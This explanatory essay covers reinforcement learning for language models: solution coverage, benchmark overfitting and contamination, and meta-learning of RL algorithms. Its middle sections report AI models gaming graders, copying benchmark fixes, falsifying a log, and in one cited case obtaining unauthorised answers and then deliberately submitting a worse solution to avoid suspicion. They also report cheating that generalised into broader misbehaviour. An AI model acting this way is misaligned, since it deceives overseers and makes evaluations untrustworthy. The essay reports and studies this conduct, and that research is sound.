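The final model solved more puzzles in 256 attempts than the base model but far fewer than the model at step 50. Some of the early growth came from learning the required format, since less than 3% of the base model's answers were validly formatted. After that, the model kept improving on single attempts until at least step 150, while its range of alternative answers shrank.

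Reinforcement learning is most likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve when the base model succeeds rarely, but often enough for training to reward some successes, as on BoxNet. When the base model already solves nearly every problem given many attempts, as on MATH500, training can add little and may lose rare solutions. The choice of training problems also matters because it determines which strategies get reinforced. Training on mathematics barely changed Qwen's coverage of 377 programming problems, from 238 to 240, but adding programming problems to the training reduced it to 228.

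Training can also change which problems a model can solve while the total stays nearly constant. In the *Flat-RLVR* (2026) experiments, GRPO training removed the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and added 5.4% in new ones.

Developers can reduce the losses by changing how they train. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, adjusted sampling to each problem's difficulty, branched partial answers into alternatives and rewarded differences between the branches. This improved pass@k more than the methods they compared it with. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) reported some success from starting attempts with other models' partial solutions, which introduces openings the model wouldn't choose itself. Zhou and Li recovered some coverage without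 further training. Blending part of the final network with its version from step 50 raised solution coverage by 37% with no loss in pass@1.

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the most detailed used 3 to 14 billion. GLM 4.5 Air is larger, but Databricks tested it with only 16 attempts per question. A larger base model will sometimes solve problems that a small one never does, which gives RL more to reinforce. But it also has more low-probability strategies to lose, and the results for small models don't show which effect would be stronger in larger ones.

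## Are the strongest current models overfitted to the tasks they are trained and tested on?

Companies that build the largest models publish little about how they train them, so outsiders have to judge the models by their test scores and their performance in use. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a mismatch between the two in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second bug and then, when told about it, bring back the first.

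Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called the more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded and narrowly focused. The other is that someone has to build each RL training environment, and people who want good scores when the model comes out may take their ideas from the tests. Before RL, nobody has to decide which tasks to include, because the model trains on nearly all the text its developers can get.

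If RL makes a model narrowly focused, the model should get worse at things it could do before. If researchers instead build training environments to resemble the tests, the model may lose no abilities, but its scores will overstate how well it does similar work. The researchers then act as an outer loop that selects training tasks by their effect on test scores.

### Two students

Sutskever illustrated the problem with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both thought the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

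This is a conjecture, and the comparison has a flaw. Someone who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented, which would help in any job. It doesn't follow that the other student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm. Testing that would require comparing the same student before and after the practice. Cheng and colleagues did this with language models and found both gains and losses in other subjects.

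Sutskever's more basic claim is that models generalise far worse than people. He thinks the talented student has something that models lack, which he just calls "it". In Patel's view, researchers could respond by continuing to add training environments or by finding a method that learns more from each one.

### What goes into a SWE-bench score

SWE-bench is a good place to look for overfitting, because developers used it for years to advertise their models. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request for an open-source Python project. The model receives this text and the project's code, then writes a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers select 500 of the better problems to form SWE-bench Verified.

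The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

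Flaws like this make scores too low, but the audit also found a problem that makes them too high. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, so this material must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem required a setting that wasn't in the description, and in its reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that setting.

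About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so a higher score would reflect memory or lucky guesses as well as skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. If the reviewers were right, only 65.9% were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the total. The reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete work through, which explains some of those passes. That leaves at least 5% of tasks where the model met a hidden or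 misleading requirement, perhaps by following the project's conventions, guessing or knowing the answer.

Models can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project's record of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, and its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the record and restricted the internet. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount.

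If the 63% holds for all its successes, Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in about 55% of tasks, but its success rate fell by only 14 percentage points when it couldn't. So although it took a shortcut, it could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking, unlike the Pong agents that could only follow their opponent.

The audits show that these scores are poor measures of programming ability, but not that RL made the models narrow, because a leaked answer would raise the score of any model that remembered it. Testing the same models on new problems is a more direct way to check for narrowness. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Liang and others in which models including o3-mini did worse on problems from outside SWE-bench. This is consistent with overfitting to the benchmark, although the outside problems may also have been harder.

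### Would anyone merge the code?

Even a sound test checks only some of what makes a patch useful. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

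That estimate allows for the reviewers' strictness. They accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. If training rewards a model only for passing tests, writing readable code doesn't increase the reward. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to narrowness, because the model may be able to write better code when someone asks for it. METR doesn't claim that the models lack this ability. The models had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after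 comments. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also mostly in code quality, which is the opposite of what you would expect if developers were sacrificing everything else for the test score.

Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was the newest model in the study. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more recent benchmark, in which maintainers wrote both the tasks and the criteria for an acceptable patch. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. The score shows that the newest models still often fail to meet maintainers' criteria, but the drop from SWE-bench scores doesn't measure overfitting, because these tasks are harder.

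Acceptance by a maintainer is an imperfect measure too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of them, and maintainers decided quickly, usually without giving a reason. When the researchers reran rejected changes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. A model trained to win approval from such reviewers could learn to make convincing claims about speed.

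### Unfamiliar games

If the strongest models were good only at their training tasks, they should do badly at games they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model learns within an episode, which none of the Atari agents had to do.

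The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50% at the release in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 99.9%. This and the 62.7% are from the same day, and they differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A long game produces more history than a model can easily use, so the harness has to keep some of it and summarise the rest. For the 99.9%, it did this with features that OpenAI had designed for the purpose. That figure measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools, so 62.7% is the one to compare with other models. Comparing 99.9%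 with the 0.50% from March would mix the improvement in the models with the effect of the harness.

A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the idea that these models can only repeat what they have practised. The foundation doesn't publish the test games, so Astra probably didn't memorise the solutions. But once a benchmark is out, developers can build many similar games and train on them, as Sutskever suspects they do. Astra would then have learned to play this kind of game, including games it had never seen, without necessarily getting better at anything else. We could distinguish this from a general improvement if we knew what OpenAI trained on, or if Astra were tested on a new kind of puzzle before anyone could prepare for it.

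OpenAI did something like this for computer security, where a model might remember old software vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026, and reports that Astra still did substantially better than its predecessor. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain all of Astra's lead, though OpenAI ran the test itself and the new tasks were the same type as the old ones.

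### Pleasing the grader

A model can do well on all these tests and still have learned the wrong goal. In every RL task, the model earns reward when the grader (the program or model that scores its output) approves. A model that understands this could aim for the approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and compare it with running to the end of a CoinRun level. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, but adding more varied tasks may not reveal a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will approve earns full reward on every task.

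Some evidence comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined copies of o3 saved during RL training on technical tasks, before any safety training. The copies were given tests of behaviour, such as whether the model would falsify a log, which it had not trained on. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about hidden checks and rewards, and searched its files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because the reasoning stayed about the same length in the log test.

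Thinking about a grader isn't the same as obeying it, so Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the measure as

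grader gap = rate(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

where f is the behaviour in question, here breaking the promise. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

| Copy of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
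| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so it could have scored very well on a test that measured only honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend when the disagreement was only about programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as RL went on, while gaps between other authorities changed little. To check the method, they applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, which had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The method doesn't always give such clear results. *Comment on Measuring Reward-Seeking* points out that in three of four coding tests, a version trained to please users still showed almost no preference for users over the grader, or a slight preference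 for the grader.

These results come from unfinished copies of one model, and it's uncertain how far they apply to released ones. After safety training, o3 falsified the log in 0.7% of attempts, down from 95.2%, and its reasoning about graders in that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders in the log test or just stopped writing those thoughts down. They found such reasoning in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns in ordinary use.

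Supervised fine-tuning can also produce this awareness, without any training by reward. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six openly available models on questions designed to tempt them into lying, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it suspected a test. In the small model Olmo 3 7B, the share of responses with such a sign rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

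Cheating makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was longer when METR counted cheated attempts as successes rather than failures, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Models can also hide their cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

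### Narrow training with broad effects

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to those tasks. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

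Here the model learned the wrong behaviour from a narrow set of tasks and generalised it widely. A narrow policy that cheated only on the original tests would have done less damage. Telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable is a partial remedy, because using it then no longer conflicts with what the developers asked for. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

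RL without much cheating may not have this effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's study on the copies of o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful cheating had been very rare in that part of o3's training. This suggests that rewarded cheating, rather than RL itself, causes the wider change. However, the two studies used different models, and the o3 copies did misbehave in other tests.

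### Would less RL help?

One response is to train models on easier problems or stop training earlier. A model learns most from problems it rarely solves, but an honest attempt at those seldom earns a reward, so the model has reason to try anything that might satisfy the grader, including cheating. Less intense training would interfere less with the other things developers want from the model. The grader gap grew during o3's training, which is consistent with this argument, but the late copy was also more capable than the early one and may simply have been better at working out what graders reward.

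*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* makes a related case for keeping copies of a model from before the heaviest RL, focusing on questions that have no checkable answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, so admitting ignorance never scores better than guessing. The essay connects this incentive with o3 making up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1.

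A better reward can solve that problem by removing the incentive to guess, which a shorter training run would only weaken. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when p was above one half.

The essay also concedes that nobody seems to have compared the philosophical work of copies of a model given different amounts of RL, and that training may suppress a model's range of ideas without deleting it. Some of that range is lost before RL on checkable tasks begins. This kind of training also improves a model's ability to follow a long argument and check each step, which a researcher needs it to do.

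Critics of the wider argument say that the drive to finish a task is much of what makes these models useful, and that a company that trained its models less would fall behind its competitors. Using easier problems might not reduce the total pressure either. If an easy problem teaches a model a tenth as much as a hard one, the developer needs ten times as many to reach the same ability, so the total harm falls only if each easy problem does less than a tenth as much harm as a hard one. To settle this, researchers would need to train models to equal ability on problems of different difficulty and then compare how often they cheated.

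## How can a system search for a learning algorithm?

Training a model on easier problems, or for less time, changes how strongly the learning algorithm optimises the model, but not the algorithm itself. People designed DQN, PPO and GRPO through years of trial and error. An outer loop can automate some of that work by testing learners and changing them so that they learn better. The main methods differ in which part of the learner the outer loop can change.

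### Scoring a learner after it has learned

Ordinary training on many tasks looks for one set of parameters that does well on all of them at once:

θ* = the θ with the highest average of Rᵢ(θ)

where Rᵢ is the expected return on task i. A search for a learning algorithm measures the return only after the learner has practised:

ω* = the ω with the highest average of Rᵢ(θᵢ(ω))

As before, ω is whatever the outer loop controls, and θᵢ(ω) is the learner's parameters after practising on task i. These parameters can differ between tasks, so the tasks no longer have to share one solution.

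Suppose a learner has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0. It practises by taking one step of gradient descent, which moves θ downhill by the slope of the loss times a learning rate α. The outer loop controls only α. There are two tasks, each with a loss to minimise:

L_A(θ) = (θ − 1)²

L_B(θ) = 2(θ + 1)²

The best θ is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. If both tasks had to share one value, the best compromise would be −1/3, with an average loss of 1.33. The outer loop instead looks for a learning rate that brings θ close to the right answer in each task. Starting from α = 0.1, one outer step goes as follows:

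1. On task A, the slope at 0 is −2, so θ moves to 0.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64.
2. On task B, the slope at 0 is 4, so θ moves to −0.4 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72.
3. The average loss after learning is 0.68.
4. As functions of α, the two losses after learning are (1 − 2α)² and 2(1 − 4α)². At α = 0.1 their slopes are −3.2 and −9.6, which average −6.4, so a higher learning rate would help.
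5. With an outer step size of 0.01, α rises by 0.064 to 0.164.

A fresh learner that starts from 0 with the new rate has an average loss of 0.34 after its one step. Further outer steps bring α to about 0.28 and the average loss to 0.11.

That learning rate suits losses about as steep as these two. On a third task with the loss 10(θ − 1)², the same learner would overshoot to θ = 5.6, and its loss would rise from 10 to about 208. The outer loop has fitted α to its meta-training tasks, much as ordinary training fits a policy to its training levels.

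### Policies that learn within their memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) doesn't need a separate learning algorithm for the inner loop because its policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the new observation, its last action, the reward and whether the episode has ended. It keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task and starts each new task with an empty memory. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

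In the corridor with the unseen door, a network that records hitting a wall and then switches sides gets more reward over its ten attempts than one that always goes right. Training therefore favours weights that produce this behaviour. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the network still improves within each new corridor because its memory changes, which is called in-context learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes the changes to the weights as slow learning and the changes to the memory as fast adaptation.

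Duan and colleagues also used random mazes in which the network earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 per step. The maze and target stayed the same for several episodes, so the best strategy was to explore efficiently in the first episode and then take the shortest route. Exploration needs no separate bonus because it leads to higher scores in the later episodes.

A simpler test used slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the network averaged 6.7 wins. The Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method, averaged 6.6, and random choices averaged 5.0. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins choices, it matched them. The network could therefore hold a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found, which means the search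 was limiting its performance.

Wang and others published a similar method in 2016. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn this way when given the history of its actions and rewards as input. In all these versions, the outer loop changes the weights, while the network's architecture, inputs and possible actions stay fixed.

### Learned starting weights

The learner can also keep ordinary gradient descent and let the outer loop choose only where it starts. This is the idea of MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. For each task i, the learner takes one or more steps from the shared starting weights θ:

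θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then changes θ to reduce the average of Lᵢ(θᵢ′), the loss after adapting. In RL, the agent plays a few episodes with the starting weights, adapts, and plays again. The outer loop uses the reward from the second set of episodes to update the starting weights.

In the example with two losses, suppose that α stays at 0.1 and the outer loop chooses the start instead. Ordinary training would choose −1/3, while MAML would choose about −0.06:

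| Starting point | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| −0.06 | 1.45 | 0.68 |

MAML picks a starting point that scores worse before practice but better afterwards. The difference is small here because there is only one parameter to adjust. In a large network, a good starting point can include features that are useful for many tasks, such as those that recognise walls.

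To compute an outer step, MAML must calculate how a change in the start affects the weights after learning. If the start moves by a small amount, the adapted θ moves by 0.8 of that amount in task A and 0.6 in task B, because the slope of the loss changes too. Computing these factors requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra time. Finn and colleagues also tried a faster version that leaves these factors out. In the example, its first outer step from 0 would move the start five times as far as the exact calculation would.

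### Learned optimisers and update rules

MAML still relies on gradient descent to turn experience into weight changes. A learned optimiser replaces that step with a small neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one called OPEN in a comparison of search methods. For each parameter of the agent, OPEN takes as input its value, its current gradient, averages of its past gradients, how far training has progressed, and whether the neuron that the parameter feeds has become inactive. It then outputs a change for that parameter. PPO still supplies the gradients, so the outer loop controls how the agent responds to them but not the objective it is trained on.

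Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) gives the outer loop much more control. In a hand-designed algorithm, people decide what the agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how those predictions should change its behaviour. Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left both open. Besides its action probabilities, the agent produces a list of 30 numbers, y, to which no one has given a meaning. The LPG network reads a short stretch of experience backwards, so that later rewards can affect how it treats earlier actions. For each step it produces two outputs, π̂ and ŷ, and the agent changes its parameters in this direction:

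change in θ ∝ average of [π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇KL(y, ŷ)]

A positive π̂ makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. KL measures how far the agent's y is from the target ŷ, so the second term moves y towards the target, with a strength set by c. The list y can affect the agent's actions only through LPG, which reads it at the next update and can use it to set π̂.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on small grid worlds and chains of states. In one grid world, some of the 30 numbers in y became high near rewards, and the high values then spread to neighbouring squares, as estimates of future reward do. A small network could recover the true expected returns from y. The outer loop had found something close to the value function, a central idea of hand-designed RL, although nobody had built it in. Learning what to predict also improved performance on the training tasks,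 where a version that was given an ordinary value function and learned only how to change the policy did much worse.

### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL applies the same approach to complex games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call its learned update rule the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so at first it gives agents useless instructions. Training it involves a population of agents, each playing its own game, and repeats four steps:

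1. Each agent plays and records its actions, rewards, action probabilities and predictions.
2. The meta-network reads this record and produces targets for the action probabilities and the predictions.
3. Each agent changes its own parameters so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. After the updates, the agents play again, and the outer loop changes the meta-network in the direction that would have given them more reward.

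Suppose an agent moves left half the time, and the meta-network sets a target of 70%. After an update, the agent moves left 55% of the time. If moving left more often increases its reward, the outer loop strengthens whatever in the meta-network led to the higher target. The agent's parameters carry over to the next update, so a target can also increase reward later by helping the agent learn.

As in LPG, the predictions have no preset meaning. Oh and colleagues found that some came to identify large upcoming rewards, while others tracked how random the agent's choices would soon be. In *disco-103*, a PyTorch version of the released rule, Asystemoffields gives the meta-network's size as 754,778 parameters. Its inputs there also include advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent expected.

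In step 4, the outer loop has to calculate how the meta-network's weights affect the agent's reward. The weights affect the targets, the targets affect the agent's parameters, and those parameters affect its actions and reward. The outer loop works backwards through the agent's updates, as in the earlier calculation of how α affected the loss after one step. The result is called a meta-gradient.

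A real agent makes too many updates for the computer to store the whole chain, so LPG traces only a limited number at a time. Goldie and colleagues point out that cutting the chain short biases the result. For instance, a rule that gives quick early progress could look better than one whose benefits appear only after thousands of updates.

Evolution strategies avoid this problem by comparing the results of different settings, without tracing how each setting led to its result. In the learning-rate example, the outer loop could try α = 0.09 and α = 0.11, which give average losses of 0.746 and 0.618. Dividing the change in loss by the change in α gives a slope of −6.4, the same as the exact calculation. When the learning algorithm is a neural network, the outer loop adds random noise to all its weights at once, trains agents with each noisy copy, and moves the weights towards the copies whose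 agents did best. The agents can train to the end, but each comparison needs a new set of training runs. Goldie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that evolution strategies often find better algorithms than meta-gradients do.

Either way, the search needs a lot of experience. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small independent experiment with DiscoRL's method, reports that finding the larger released rule, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. An earlier version, Disco57, used about 34 billion steps across 57 Atari games. Gaspard's search took about 616 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time and 225 million steps, on much simpler games generated by neural networks with random weights.

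### Evolving programs

The outer loop can also search for a rule written as a formula or a program. Gradients don't work here because code changes in discrete steps. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even a small change to an update rule can make an agent learn in a completely different way.

Evolution needs only a score for each program. It starts with a population of programs and randomly changes some of them, for instance by replacing an addition with a multiplication. It may also swap parts between two programs. The outer loop trains a model with each new program, keeps the programs that lead to the best results, and repeats.

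Two well-known searches, AutoML-Zero (2020) and the work of Co-Reyes and others (2021), built their candidates from a fixed library of operations. AutoML-Zero searched for whole machine-learning programs. Co-Reyes and others searched only for the loss function of an agent similar to DQN and left the rest of the agent unchanged. One of the losses they found, DQNReg, is short enough to write out:

δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′))

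loss = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The first line is the usual DQN error. It compares the agent's estimate for an action with the reward it received plus the best estimate for the next state, where γ reduces the weight of later rewards. DQN minimises δ² alone, while the new rule adds a term that penalises high estimates. If the target stayed fixed and the estimate could change freely, the loss would be lowest at δ = −0.05, with the estimate slightly below the target. This counteracts DQN's known tendency to overestimate how good actions are. Unlike a list of 754,778 weights, the formula shows how the new rule differs from the old one.

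Most random changes to a program are useless, so evolution has to test many programs. Goldie and colleagues report that the search that found the optimiser Lion evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run, even though it started from hand-designed optimisers. That search used supervised learning, where each test is quick. Tests take longer in RL because each one requires an agent to practise in a simulator. Programs with different structures are also hard to run side by side on a GPU, which slows the search further.

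### Language models that write algorithms

A language model can propose informed changes to an algorithm instead of random ones. Goldie and colleagues tested a system in which o3-mini received a hand-designed algorithm, proposed a change to its code, received the new version's performance results, and then proposed another change. Such systems typically test tens of programs instead of thousands.

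*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model edit five parts of a working RL program: those that handle observations, value targets, the loss for value estimates, the policy's objective, and exploration. The search first changes one part at a time and gives more attempts to the parts where changes have helped. It then combines the best versions and allows changes to several parts at once, because an edit to one part may help only if another changes too. After each round, the system adds a written summary of what distinguished the best programs to the model's next prompt.

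To save computing time, the search tests programs in stages. A new program trains an agent for 50,000 steps with one random seed. Promising programs then get 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the five best get a million steps with three. Li and colleagues estimate that fully testing 230 programs would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, compared with about 87 for testing them in stages.

Short tests can reject programs that learn slowly at first, and even full tests are unreliable. On one robot task, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different seeds. Li and colleagues choose the winner from the five finalists by its score in the full tests, so that score is likely to include some luck. Using it as the final result would make the program look better than it is.

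In the main experiments, each search also used only one task. The agents started from scratch every time, so the search rewarded better learning, but a program could also score better by fitting the peculiarities of that task. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of luck in training but doesn't prevent this specialisation.

### Cost, freedom and readability

The methods demand very different amounts of computing and give people very different results to inspect:

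| Method | What the outer loop changes | Main cost or scale | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | All the weights of a policy with memory | A long RL run over many tasks | No |
| MAML | Starting weights | A gradient through a gradient at each outer step | The learning rule, but not the weights |
| DiscoRL | A network that sets an agent's targets | 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours (Disco103) | Hardly at all |
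| Evolved programs | Operations and constants | 30,000 programs in one run (Lion) | Often |
| RLDiscover | Code in five parts of an algorithm | About 87 GPU-hours for 230 programs | Yes |

These figures aren't a fair ranking of the methods. Disco103 came from a single search that used 103 games and agents that learned from images, while the RLDiscover figure is for a search on one simulated robot task. The language model also starts with a large advantage, because people have already written the algorithm it edits and the research papers it learned from.

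Code can in principle express any algorithm, but a language model tends to stay close to known ones. When Goldie and colleagues asked o3-mini to improve an optimiser using OPEN's many inputs, many of its programs produced errors. The best program in one experiment was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser the search had started from. They couldn't use the language model on LPG, because there was no suitable hand-designed algorithm to start from. Neural networks were the only option that could make good use of many inputs. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, so luck may have affected some of these comparisons.

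Goldie and colleagues also tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by finding a rule with a neural network and then fitting a readable formula to it. This worked for a rule with few inputs but failed for OPEN, where the search settled on formulas with almost constant outputs.

Readable code can help researchers tell whether a small improvement reflects a hard task or a poor search, which the score alone can't show. The RLDiscover search on a four-legged robot called Ant improved the score by only 1.4%. Li and colleagues read the winning program and saw that three of its parts were unchanged, including the loss for value estimates, which nearly every other winning program had replaced. They concluded that the search had explored too little, and a new search that started from a stronger program improved the score by 27.3%.

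### Quick adaptation or a new agent

RL² and MAML store knowledge of their tasks in the same weights that choose the actions. When an RL² network enters a new maze, it can already see and move, so it only has to find the target and can improve within a few episodes. But those weights fit one network with a particular set of inputs and actions. A policy with four possible actions can't play a game that needs eighteen. For this reason, Oh et al. classify RL² as specific to one domain and note that MAML, too, doesn't clearly separate the agent from its learning algorithm.

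LPG separates them by limiting what the update rule can see. It never receives the observation or the list of possible actions, only the probability of the action that the agent took, along with rewards and predictions. Its outer loop also averages over agents with different random starting weights:

η* = the η with the highest average return at the end of an agent's life, over tasks and starting weights

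where η stands for the weights of the update rule. Memorising good weights for one agent would not help the next, so the rule has to contain a way of improving whichever agent it meets.

DiscoRL uses the same separation. In Gaspard's experiment, the outer loop found a rule using games with 33 input numbers and four actions. The frozen rule could train new agents on Atari games with 128 input numbers, and on tasks with between 3 and 18 actions. Evolved and hand-edited losses also carry over to new tasks. DQNReg is defined in terms of rewards and value estimates, not any particular game, so it can train a DQN-style agent on any task with a fixed list of actions.

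The disadvantage is that every new agent starts with random weights and must learn to see and act from scratch. Gaspard gave each agent 4 million steps of practice, and the published tests of DiscoRL on Atari used 200 million. The RL² network, by contrast, adapted to its slot machines within ten pulls. People may also have to adjust the rule for each new task. For example, LPG and the optimisers that o3-mini wrote both need a suitable learning rate.

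A rule written as code can still contain knowledge of its tasks. RLDiscover can rewrite how an agent processes its observations, so a program found on one robot could include assumptions about that robot's sensors.

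## When does a meta-trained system learn to learn, and when does it memorise its tasks?

An outer loop scores a learner after it practises on a task, but the learner can score well without learning from the practice. If it can identify which training task it has been given, it can output an answer stored in its weights without using the practice data. Such a learner has no stored answer for an unfamiliar task and hasn't learned to work one out from the data.

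### Recognising the task instead of learning it

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with pose prediction. The learner sees a few images of an object on a table, each labelled with the object's angle, and has to predict the angle in a new image. Each object's angle is measured from its own reference pose, so the learner needs the labelled images to work out the reference pose of an unfamiliar object.

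Training used only 50 objects, so a network can store all 50 reference poses, recognise the object in the new image and work out its angle. It gets a low training error without using the labelled images. The network fails on objects outside the training set, but an ordinary test on held-out images would not show this, because it still works on new images of the same 50 objects.

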